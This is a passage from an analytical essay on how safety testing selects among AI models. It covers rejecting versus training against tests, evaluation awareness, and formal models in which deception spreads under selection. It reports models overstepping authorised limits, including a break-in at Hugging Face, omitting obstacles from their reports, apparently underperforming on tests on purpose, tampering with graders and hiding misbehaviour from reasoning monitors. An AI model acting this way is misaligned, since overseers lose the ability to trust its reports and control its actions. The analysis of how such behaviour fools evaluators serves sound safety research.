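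The model had also improved in being less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. A more persistent agent may be more likely to overstep limits, so this improvement and one of the faults could have the same cause. If so, a developer who selects against overstepping limits will tend to get less persistent models too.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI gave up the release but planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. The decision was partly subset selection and partly breeding. The base may be free of the faults if they came from the last stage of training, but if they came from an earlier stage, the next model inherits them and further training has to remove them.

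On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause over a separate incident. We don't know whether GPT-6.2 was built from the GPT-6.1 base, but seven weeks, some of them without training, left little time to train a new one.

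Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the new model's tests. The model performed about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled GPT-6.1, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, although we can't tell from the comparison with GPT-6 Astra whether GPT-6.1 or the new model was worse. Evidently OpenAI can decide to release a model even if it reports on its work somewhat less honestly than an earlier one.

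### Rejecting a model or training it until it passes

MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that whether pressure to pass a safety test produces models that merely pass it depends on how the developer uses the test. Some people expect any such pressure to have this effect, so they doubt that safety tests can help with selection at all.

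In his example, 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights lets a misaligned model that failed the test pass it while remaining misaligned.

One developer discards every model that fails a safety test and tries another training method at random until a model passes. If 100 runs produce 10 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones, and 9 of each pass, then a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Another developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training then probably makes the tiny change that lets a misaligned model pass, so a passing model is aligned only about 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

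MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But anybody can look up the translation before coming to you if you put the offer and the sentence on a poster.

Rejecting models that fail the test works better than training on it because the training process never receives the test result. The models that pass are a fair sample of the passing models that training produces anyway. This partly avoids Goodhart's law, but only if the pass mark is fixed and each attempt is a fresh random one. A developer who keeps the top scorer of many models, or uses old results to choose the next method, is again searching for high scores. MacDermott accepts that developers usually work this way, but thinks it is still much closer to random retries than to training on the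 test.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 falls somewhere between rejecting a model and training against the tests. The company rejected the model by cancelling its release. But if it aims the next round of reinforcement learning at the tests GPT-6.1 failed, those tests become part of training, and passing them is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been for GPT-6.1.

MacDermott's result also depends on how often training produces aligned models. He concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding the models that fail raises the chance of alignment to only 2%.

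A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the rule that a developer should always keep the test out of training. It writes the argument as odds, with $A$ for an aligned model and $T$ for a passed test:

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid\neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, which measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. But it may raise the second, which measures how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose it made the test useless, so that every model passed, but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A passing model would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% under rejection. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, before a model's values have settled and before it can fake a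 pass. The reply also gives an example of the opposite effect, in which rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes may favour one that never honestly confesses any.

Rejecting models is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so a developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion, so a passing model would cost about $56 billion on average.

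Another difficulty is that successive runs are not independent. The same people usually choose all the methods, and alignment may be easy for every method or hard for every method. The more models fail before one passes, the less likely the passing model is to be aligned. Suppose there is an even chance that half of all runs produce an aligned model and an even chance that none do, and the test is right 90% of the time. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is 75%. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the probability is only 19%, because five failures suggest that none of the runs produce an aligned model.

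### What a pass is worth

The arithmetic is less discouraging when most runs go well. Suppose that 20% of runs produce a misaligned model, and that the test catches 80% of those but wrongly rejects 10% of the good models. Out of 100 runs:

| | Good | Misaligned | Misaligned share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Rejected | 8 | 16 | 67% |
| Passed | 72 | 4 | 5.3% |

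Discarding the models that fail the test cuts the misaligned share from 20% to 5.3%. A third of the discarded models are aligned. If training had instead taught every model to pass, the misaligned share would still be 20%.

All this requires knowing what share of misaligned models a test catches, which developers seldom do. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different on a test that catches 60% of problems than on one that catches 99%. If 97 out of 100 models pass and no good model ever fails, about one in 49 of the models that pass the weaker test is misaligned, compared with about one in 3,200 for the stronger test.

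A developer could estimate the test's catch rate by training models to have known faults (researchers call such models "model organisms") and counting how many the test catches. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, so the estimate could be too high.

### Copying the models that passed

If the developer breeds from the survivors, the four misaligned models matter more. Suppose the developer copies the 76 that passed, refills the population to 100 and gives everyone the same test again. The copies inherit whatever let those four through, so they always pass. Good models still face a 10% chance of wrongful rejection every time. After $n$ tests, the misaligned share is

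$$\frac{4}{4+72\times0.9^{\,n-1}}$$

The share of misaligned models is 12.5% after ten tests, counting the first, and passes one half after 29. It rises only because the test keeps discarding some of the good models.

A stricter test can therefore make things worse. Suppose a second version catches 90% of misaligned models but wrongly rejects 30% of good ones:

| Number of tests | Misaligned share, original test | Misaligned share, stricter test |
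| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 20 | 29% | 97% |

The stricter test is better for a developer who tests once and far worse for one who breeds from the results.

These figures assume that a misaligned model's pass is a lasting property while a good model's failure is bad luck. If both were luck, a misaligned model would face a fresh 80% chance of being caught on a second test, which would lower the misaligned share from 5.3% to 1.2%. If both were lasting properties, every model that passed once would pass again, and the share would stay at 5.3%. A developer can partly check which is true by giving identical copies of a model the same test several times. The next section describes simulated populations that are tested repeatedly in this way.

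### Different motives behind the same behaviour

A model doesn't have to be built to deceive in order to keep passing safety tests. In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, an account of which motives training is likely to leave in an AI system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, explains how the account works.

The model's basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", meaning a piece of the network's processing that drives its actions. A pattern leads to actions, the actions lead to a score, and the score affects whether training strengthens the pattern or replaces it. The model asks which patterns, through the actions they cause in training, do most to ensure that they still have influence once people are using the system. The follow-up describes three kinds that do well:

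- **Fitness-seekers** want a high score, or to be selected, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, and want to be selected because it would give them the power to pursue it.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower drives that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that returns the answers a software test expects.

If one course of action scores best, kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers all take it, so a test that looks only at actions gives them the same result. If 85% of the candidates are kludges, 10% are fitness-seekers and 5% are schemers, and they all pass, selection leaves those shares unchanged. In the Price equation, the covariance between score and motive is zero, so the mix depends entirely on what training produced before the test. If the scoring has a loophole, all three exploit it and score higher than an honest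 model that refuses to.

The motives matter because the three kinds of model would behave differently later. Once deployed, a schemer might try to disable oversight or influence how its developer trains the next model. A capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to get a high score, including manipulating people. A kludge is less likely to carry out a plan unlike anything in its training.

The same uncertainty applies when a model fails a test. GPT-6.1's inaccurate reports could have come from a habit of making work look finished or from a more general aim of appearing successful. Withholding the model is sensible in either case. More training is riskier because, although it might replace a bad habit with a good one, it might teach a model with the more general aim to misreport in ways that are harder to detect.

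The behavioural selection model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how common each motive is. By its own account, the follow-up also leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives, and this reflection could turn out to be the main influence on them. Motives may also shift after release, particularly if systems gain longer memories and exchange more information with one another, and earlier test results would then no longer fully describe the model.

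### Models that recognise a test

The models discussed so far have behaved the same way in the test as anywhere else, but a model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested, can behave differently during the test.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for signs that OpenAI's models recognised when they were being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it might be undergoing an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. These figures count only what a model writes, so the fall could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, or only that it mentioned them less often.

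OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, reversing the earlier decline. It also found that the newer model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which makes a count of its remarks about being tested harder to trust. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests without saying so.

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it otherwise would. The danger is a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Suppose half of the misaligned models in the earlier example always recognise the test and behave well in it. The catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, and the misaligned share among the models that pass rises from 5.3% to 14.3%. If all of them do, the share is 21.7%, worse than the 20% with no test, because the test now discards only good models. In the reply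 to MacDermott, this reversal, where misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, is the case that truly deserves to be called Goodhart's curse.

Discarding every model that mentions being tested would keep both the models that don't recognise tests and those that recognise them without mentioning it. Ofria's filter in Avida had a similar effect when it removed organisms that copied themselves quickly during the test but kept those that stopped copying while being tested.

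Evaluation awareness could also hide a model's abilities. OpenAI grades dangerous biological abilities by level, with "Critical" above "High". GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High level and slightly better overall on those for the Critical level, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. He may be right, but the tests also differed, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

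### Varied tests, reserved tests and internals

One remedy is to use several tests that fail in different ways. MacDermott suggests that a few decent detectors could work as well as one excellent detector if they are independent. In the worked example, a second independent test with the same error rates would reduce the misaligned share to 1.2%. If the second test missed exactly the same misaligned models as the first, the share would be 5.8%, slightly higher than after one test, because the second test would remove only good models.

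GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of test can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The company then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint. A developer choosing between the two models on one of these tests would pick a different model from a developer using the other. (An attack on a supplier also takes skill, so the stronger model may have succeeded partly because it was more able.)

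Another remedy is to make the test so similar to ordinary use that a model has few clues it is being tested. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply. A program then labelled the replies for safety problems. In *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI acknowledges that traffic changes over time and is hard to reconstruct faithfully. For agents, the reconstruction also has to include the tools and files they would have used, which gives a model more chances to notice that something is wrong.

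OpenAI used a larger simulation for GPT-6 Astra, with more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex. Even a simulation that size can miss rare behaviour. If a fault never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, a tester could be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would more likely than not be missed, yet it would occur about ten times in a million tasks after release.

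A developer can also reserve some tests for the final decision alone. But the developer learns from a failed test what to fix. Once OpenAI knew that GPT-6.1 overstepped its scope, any work to correct this made the tests that had revealed it somewhat less informative, and a fair check of the next model would need new ones. The new tests might also share the old ones' blind spots. Researchers could measure this by training a model against one of several detectors and seeing how much worse the others become at finding the behaviour that remains.

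None of these tests distinguishes between motives that lead to the same actions. Some researchers hope to do this by examining the activity inside a model's network while it works. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training may raise scores on alignment tests without changing what drives a model. It argues that most current ways of describing a model's character rely on behaviour in familiar situations, and that researchers need evidence that can decide between competing accounts of its motives.

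Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even a good reading of a model's internals may not persuade anyone to give up a valuable model. Internal evidence could still help people understand why a particular action is so bad. Redwood Research also cautions against searching too hard for bad behaviour, because a tester who pushes hard enough might make any model look misaligned. The GPT-6.1 decision fits the view that persuasive evidence probably has to be behavioural, since OpenAI gave up a planned release over behaviour that was easy to explain to anyone.

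Redwood Research and MacDermott disagree about how a developer should use a working detector. Redwood Research sees value in using one to develop better training techniques, and possibly in training against it directly if it is robust enough. MacDermott expects training against a detector to ruin it. His example assumes that a model can evade the detector with a tiny change to its weights, so the disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can build a detector, based on behaviour or internals, that a model can't evade this way.

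## Simulations and theorems about populations of tested models

In the previous section's calculation, repeatedly testing the same population raised the share of misaligned models, but this assumed exact copies and a test that never changed. Three formal studies from 2026 cover more complicated populations. One is a simulation of models that inherit and mutate "beliefs" while evaluators test them. Harris proves theorems about AI systems that design their own successors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, calculate which behaviour spreads when people penalise systems that fail an evaluation. None of the three uses a real AI model, so their results depend entirely on their assumptions.

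### Beliefs with a test signal and a true value

In the simulation, published in April 2026, each model is a set of beliefs. Each belief has a *signal*, which is how good it makes the model look when a test question brings it up, and a *true value*, which is how good its effects would be if the model were deployed. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. The test measures only the signals. Models with better signals leave more descendants, which inherit their beliefs.

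The simplest version draws signals and true values from bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of $r$ between them. Some beliefs are therefore deceptive before any selection happens, and a little geometry gives their share. Write the true value $v$ in terms of the signal $a$ and an independent random number $e$:

$$v=r\,a+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

We can plot each belief as a point, with $a$ on the horizontal axis and $e$ on the vertical axis. Because $a$ and $e$ are independent and follow the same bell curve, the points spread equally in all directions from the centre. The share of beliefs in any wedge from the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360°.

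Beliefs with a positive signal lie to the right of the vertical axis. Beliefs with a true value of exactly zero lie on a line through the centre that slopes down to the right, at an angle of $\arcsin(r)$ below the horizontal. The deceptive beliefs fill the wedge between that line and the lower half of the vertical axis. Its angle is $\pi/2-\arcsin(r)$, so their share is

$$\frac{\pi/2-\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}=\frac14-\frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}$$

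This gives 25% for a test unrelated to true value ($r$ = 0) and about 10% for $r$ = 0.8, which would be a very good correlation for a safety test. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so at $r$ = 0.8 about a fifth of the beliefs that look good are bad. As tests improve, the share of all beliefs that look good but are bad falls slowly, and it is still above 2% at $r$ = 0.99.

### Selection with and without mutation

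Without mutation, the simulated population can only reshuffle the beliefs it started with. The outcome then depends heavily on luck, because the whole population eventually descends from a few founders, and any deceptive beliefs those founders happened to hold become permanent. Even runs with a correlation of 0.8 differed in how many deceptive beliefs became permanent.

Another version drew the beliefs from several clusters, most of them good on average. When a deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end. Stronger selection pressure hardly changed the outcome, since selection can't do better than the best founder, and weaker selection will probably reach that founder too, but more slowly.

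Mutation creates variation for selection to act on. At the highest selection pressure, the average final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. However, the average true value was slightly negative and fell as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 at the lowest pressure to −0.083 at the highest. The drop was small, but it happened while test scores were improving a lot.

Some versions also let a question activate related beliefs. Each belief and question had a random list of 16 numbers, and the more closely their lists matched, the more strongly the question activated the belief. This made little difference by itself, but together with mutation it raised the average score to 0.99. The paper suggests that beliefs with poor signals spread by being close to beliefs with good ones. Biologists call this genetic linkage, and it resembles Price's example of a prospector who collected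 silver without looking for it.

### Mutation, changing tests and better evaluators

The most complicated version compared several changes against a baseline, with 53 runs of each. Three of them matter most here:

- **Mutation** alone raised the test score by 0.150.
- **Changing tests**, in which evaluators identified common deceptive beliefs and went after them, had no significant effect on the score and lowered average true value by 0.060.
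- **Improving evaluators**, which meant that the correlation between signal and true value rose over time, cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the test score by 0.101.

Only the combination of all three reduced deception without lowering the score. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points, and average true value rose by 0.122.

The paper's conclusion claims a little more than this, listing fitness, meaning the test score, among three measures that improved significantly. The score in the combined version was actually 0.006 below the baseline (p = 0.554). If the combination made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. The abstract describes fitness as maintained, which is closer to the evidence.

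The lower score under improving evaluators is also probably not a real loss, though the paper calls the sacrifice economically destructive. A test that stops rewarding deceptive beliefs will give lower scores to models that have them, so a lower score doesn't mean the models are worse. Here, average true value went up, if anything.

The simulation did not test the changes in pairs, so we can't tell whether changing the tests is necessary, or whether mutation and better evaluators would have done as well without it. The simulation also assumes better evaluators by raising the correlation, which confirms that a better test would be worth having but doesn't show how to build one. Nor does it show how evaluators could identify the common deceptive beliefs, and a developer who could do that reliably would have solved most of the problem already.

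### AI systems that design their successors

Mutations in the simulation are random changes to a belief, but an AI system that writes its own successor could change nearly everything in one step and would almost never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors. People cannot change these probabilities and control only fitness, the amount of computing resources they give to a program's descendants.

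As in survival of the flattest, a program's own fitness doesn't determine how well its lineage does in the long run. Fitness here is the factor by which a program's resources multiply in one generation. In a hypothetical example, program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, A's lineage is 3 times its original size and B's is 512 times (1 × 2⁹). If the two started equal, B's descendants make up more than 99% of the population, although anyone who tested A and B at the start would have preferred A.

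The *lineage exponent* captures this long-run success. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

It is the average growth factor per generation, where the average is geometric because growth multiplies. In the example, A has an exponent of 1 and B has an exponent of 2. (The limit doesn't always exist. Harris gives the case of a lineage that alternates between two levels of fitness for longer and longer periods, and he uses upper and lower limits to deal with it.)

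A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because everything the descendant produces also belongs to the ancestor's lineage. In one of his examples, each program designs a better or a worse successor with equal probability. The first program has fitness 1, the first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, and so on. The first program has an exponent of 2, and only programs reached by an unbroken chain of improvements keep it. A single worse design in a program's ancestry permanently lowers its exponent, and its descendants' share of the population shrinks towards zero.

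This is awkward for safety testing. A test examines a program that exists, whereas its exponent depends on programs that nobody has designed yet.

### The locking condition

Fitness does not always rise in this model. It declines if every program designs only successors that are slightly less fit than itself. To rule this out, Harris adds a condition he calls *η-locking*. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only more locked copies. If there is also an upper limit on the fitness that any program can reach, average fitness converges to that limit.

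As a numerical example of the proof, suppose fitness can't exceed 5 and η is 10%. We set a threshold slightly below the maximum, say 4.8, and divide the population into locked programs with fitness above 4.8 and all other programs.

Some locked line in the high group multiplies by more than 4.8 in every generation, and all its offspring stay in the group. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Most of it has fitness of 4.8 or less. An unlocked program might have a fitness of up to 5, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies that join the high group, so it adds at most 4.5 offspring to the rest of the population. The high group therefore comes to make up nearly all of the population. The same argument works for any threshold below 5, so average fitness must approach 5.

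The guarantee is much weaker if each program only has a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, without any locking. The theorem then guarantees a long-run geometric average of just 0.5 (10% of 5), and fitness may go up and down forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking isn't enough to get rid of the low-fitness programs, because a new design can be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and many of those offspring may be useless.

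A population can also converge to maximum fitness without a good outcome. Harris shows that, under suitable conditions, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average usefulness of programs with maximum fitness, which may be low. The conditions exclude the case where one bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe. This exclusion matters because even if 99.9% of a million running programs are close to maximum fitness, the other 1,000 are not.

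### Selection for capability and deception together

For AI safety, the most important result concerns evaluators whom a program can deceive. Let a program's fitness be the sum of what it earns through real capability and what it earns by deceiving the people who judge it. Suppose that capability can contribute anything from 1 to 3, and deception anything from 0 to 2:

| | No deception (0) | Full deception (2) |
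| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest capability (1) | 1 | 3 |
| Highest capability (3) | 3 | 5 |

A program reaches the maximum fitness of 5 only if it has the most capability and the most deception possible. Under locking, average fitness approaches 5, so average capability and average deception must approach their maximums of 3 and 2. If average fitness is 4.9, for example, average capability must be at least 2.9 and average deception at least 1.9. Selection for capability therefore doesn't protect against deception, since the population ends up with both.

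If two fully capable programs, one honest and one deceptive, start with equal shares of the population and only make exact copies of themselves, the deceptive one outnumbers the honest one by about 165 to 1 after ten generations.

The theorem assumes that capability and deception are independent, so that any level of one can occur with any level of the other and successors inherit them separately. Suppose instead that each unit of deception reduces capability by 1.5 units. The best honest program still has fitness 3, but adding one unit of deception would lower the total to 2.5, so selection favours honesty. If each unit of deception reduces capability by only half a unit, two units raise the total from 3 to 4, and selection favours deception again. For real systems, the outcome depends on whether deceiving an evaluator raises fitness more than the lost capability lowers it. Capable models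 might also be better at deception, in which case the two would rise together even faster.

### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests, provisionally, that people should base reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, and not on human judgement. In the example, deception would then not raise a program's fitness, and every fully capable program would have fitness 3.

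Switching to objective criteria removes the advantage of deception but doesn't create a disadvantage. If 80% of the programs are already deceptive when people switch, selection won't lower that share. The advice is therefore much more useful while the population is still honest.

He also says that objective criteria would not eliminate reward hacking, and his theorem shows why. Suppose the automated test has a flaw that a program can exploit for up to 2 points. If we replace "deception" with "exploiting the flaw" in the table, nothing else changes, and the population converges to maximum capability and maximum exploitation. Switching to objective criteria still has an advantage, because developers can repair a test once they notice the flaw, but they may never notice deception if the programs are good at it.

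The two may not be separate in practice. The Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its markers both exploited an automated measurement and hid what the researchers wanted to know.

Lo and Zhao cite two more cases. In the first, developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong optimisation the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. The second is OpenAI's 2026 evaluation of about 1,200 agents, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity there was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system. Neither case involved breeding, so they are only a loose test of the advice. But a model that keeps misbehaviour out of its written reasoning also hides it from human readers, so selecting against an automated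 grader could produce some of the deception of people that the advice is meant to avoid.

Objective criteria are also easier to find for some properties than for others. A program can check whether an agent carried out an injected instruction, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an agent's report on a week of work omitted anything important.

### Penalties and the strategies that avoid them

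Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, use a different model. In it, a helpful AI system devotes part of its resources to serving people, leaving less for its own replication, while a self-directed system devotes everything to replication. People evaluate the systems and restrict the replication of any they judge to be self-directed, for example by limiting deployment or withholding computing resources.

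Four inherited strategies compete under this control. None of them requires the system to plan or to understand its situation.

- **Self-direction** ignores the evaluation and usually gets the penalty.
- **Compliance** provides the service, at a cost $c$.
- **Display** stays self-directed but pays a cost $c_D$ to look helpful to the evaluators.
- **Escape** pays a cost $c_E$ to replicate through channels that people don't control.

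The penalty $\pi$ is the share of its offspring that a system loses when evaluators judge it self-directed. They make mistakes at a rate of $\epsilon$ in both directions, so they miss some self-directed systems and penalise some compliant ones. Relative to a self-directed system without any penalty, the strategies grow by these factors in each generation:

$$S=1-(1-\epsilon)\pi,\qquad C=(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi),\qquad D=1-c_D,\qquad E=1-c_E$$

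Compliance has to beat self-direction first. Setting $C>S$ and collecting the terms that contain $\pi$ gives a lower bound on the penalty:

$$\pi>\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\,\epsilon}$$

With perfect evaluation, this means that a system must lose more from the penalty than from providing the service. Evaluation errors raise the minimum penalty, because some self-directed systems escape it and some compliant ones receive it.

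Compliance also has to beat the cheaper of display and escape, and this gives an upper bound:

$$\pi<\frac{\min(c_D,c_E)-c}{\epsilon\,(1-c)}$$

In Lo and Zhao's worked example, compliance costs 10%, display 15% and escape 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. With these values, compliance beats the other two only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556.

| Penalty | Self-direction | Compliance | Display | Escape | Winner |
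| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-direction |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliance |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

The surprising upper bound arises because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake. A harsher penalty therefore hurts these systems, while the growth factors for display and escape stay the same. Wrongful rejection also caused the damage in the previous section's breeding example.

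It follows that the accuracy of the evaluation matters more than the size of the penalty. Keeping the other numbers in the example and changing only the error rate gives these ranges:

| Error rate | Penalties that favour compliance |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Anything above 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 30% | None |

At a 5% error rate, even a penalty that stops replication completely is safe. Once the error rate reaches about 27%, no penalty works. The same is true at the original error rate of 10% if the display cost is 11% instead of 15%.

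### How much depends on perfect display

The model assumes that display always succeeds, so a display system never gets a penalty, while a truly compliant one does 10% of the time. If display systems also got one 10% of the time, compliance would beat display at every penalty, because it reduces growth less and carries the same risk. In the worked example, escape would never win either and the upper bound would disappear, because compliance has a growth factor of 0.81 even under the maximum penalty.

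So the warning about harsh penalties applies when fakes pass the evaluation more reliably than genuine cases do. This is plausible, because a system shaped entirely by the need to look good may well look better than one that also has to be useful, and a model with evaluation awareness could behave perfectly whenever it recognises a test. But Lo and Zhao summarise the condition as "evaluation is imperfect", and it is stronger than that.

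Selection between compliance and display would also be slow. At a penalty of 0.9, display has an advantage of less than 4% per generation, and after 50 generations it outnumbers compliance by about six to one. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year, so 50 generations would take between 12 and 50 years. Neither evaluation methods nor costs are likely to stay the same for that long.

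They also consider what happens when people lose control over replication. A population dominated by display has looked helpful all along, and when the penalties end, people discover that it never was, even though no system has changed its behaviour. A truly compliant population does better at first, but if people then give helpful systems no advantage, their share declines because helping reduces their replication. If helping reduces replication by 5% per generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰).

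Helpfulness can survive without penalties if it works as insurance. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them. Suppose a failure happens in a fraction $p$ of generations, and people then restore only the copies that have been helpful. A lineage in which no copy ever helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. If a share $f$ of the copies helps, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

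$$p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-cf)$$

This is highest at $f=p/c$, or at $f=1$ if $p$ exceeds $c$. If failures happen in 5% of generations and the penalty for helping is 10%, selection favours a lineage in which half the copies help. The result holds only if people can tell which copies were helpful, and it weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves.

### Where the studies agree and clash

In all three models, selection acts on what evaluators reward, and optimizing harder for an imperfect measure can make the results worse. In the belief simulation, stronger selection lowered average true value once there was mutation. In Harris's model, stronger selection leads to as much deception as the programs can reach. In the third, harsher penalties eventually replace actual compliance with the appearance of it.

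Harris predicts that a population will end up with systems that are both highly capable and highly deceptive, while Lo and Zhao predict that either compliance or display wins. They differ because capability brings in resources in Harris's model, whereas helping people uses up resources in Lo and Zhao's. In Lo and Zhao's example, a system that both helped people and spent resources on display would have a growth factor of at most 0.77, lower than that of any winner. Harris's model fits abilities such as writing good code, which customers pay for and selection will therefore reward directly. Lo and Zhao's model is more apt for staying within authorised limits, because a system that does so may finish fewer tasks.

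The studies also differ on whether it helps to preserve existing models. In Harris's theorem, locked copies guarantee the highest fitness, but they also preserve the best deceivers if deception raises fitness. The belief simulation got its best result with mutation and tests that kept changing. These results are compatible because the theorem assumes that a program's fitness never changes. When evaluators detect a deception, a program that used to score 5 may score 3 or less, and the theorem no longer applies.

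Locking could even help at that point, if a capable and honest copy is still available to take over. This depends on how long the old test was in use. In the earlier example, one program in 166 is honest after ten generations, and about one in 120 billion after 50, which in any real population means none. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion in a different way. If people start to favour helpful systems only after control has ended, those systems have to recover from whatever share they have left, which takes longer the more people delay.

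This gives developers a reason to improve the test early and to store old models outside the population, where selection can't remove them. It is less clear who should do the testing. Harris would rather leave human judgement out of the decision. In the penalty model, it makes no difference whether a person or a program evaluates the models, since the bounds depend only on the error rate and the strategies' costs. An automated test that is easy to fool would be worse than a careful human judge.

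### Numbers that nobody has measured

Each study includes a quantity that its author can set but a real developer can't observe: the true value of every belief in the belief simulation, the part of fitness that comes from deception in Harris's theorem, and the cost of display in the penalty model. Running a simulation more often makes its averages more precise, but it doesn't reveal these quantities for an actual language model or show whether the studies' categories fit one. A real network may not contain separate beliefs with fixed values, and the same system may comply in one setting and put on a display in another.

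Lo and Zhao show how much can depend on the missing numbers. They drew 400,000 random combinations of their model's settings and checked how often selection favoured enough helpfulness for the human population to survive. This happened in 2.4% of combinations with their baseline ranges, and in 99.7% when they moved four of the ranges in a favourable direction. They describe the ranges as illustrative and warn against reading either figure as a probability.

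All three also leave out AI systems that work out how people are selecting them and adjust. The beliefs in the simulation don't respond to the test, although its paper proposes a future version in which models try to maximise their signals. Harris's programs can't change how they design successors in response to what people do, and they don't communicate with one another. Lo and Zhao note that more capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that evaluate them. A system that could do this could switch to display during a single test instead of over many generations.

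Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers. A developer could estimate how often an evaluation penalises good behaviour by running it on systems whose behaviour people have checked thoroughly. Researchers could also plant faults in small models, use a test known to miss some of those faults to select which models to breed, and count the faults in each generation. That would show whether the missed faults spread as quickly as the equations predict, though planted faults may be inherited differently from faults that arise on their own.

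## The proposal to breed AI systems under human control

In Lo and Zhao's penalty model, helpfulness could die out once people lose control over which systems multiply. Some researchers think competition between AI developers will cause that loss, while others think people can keep breeding AI systems much as they breed livestock. Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether today's market counts as breeding and how complete human control has to be.

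### Why competition might favour selfish systems

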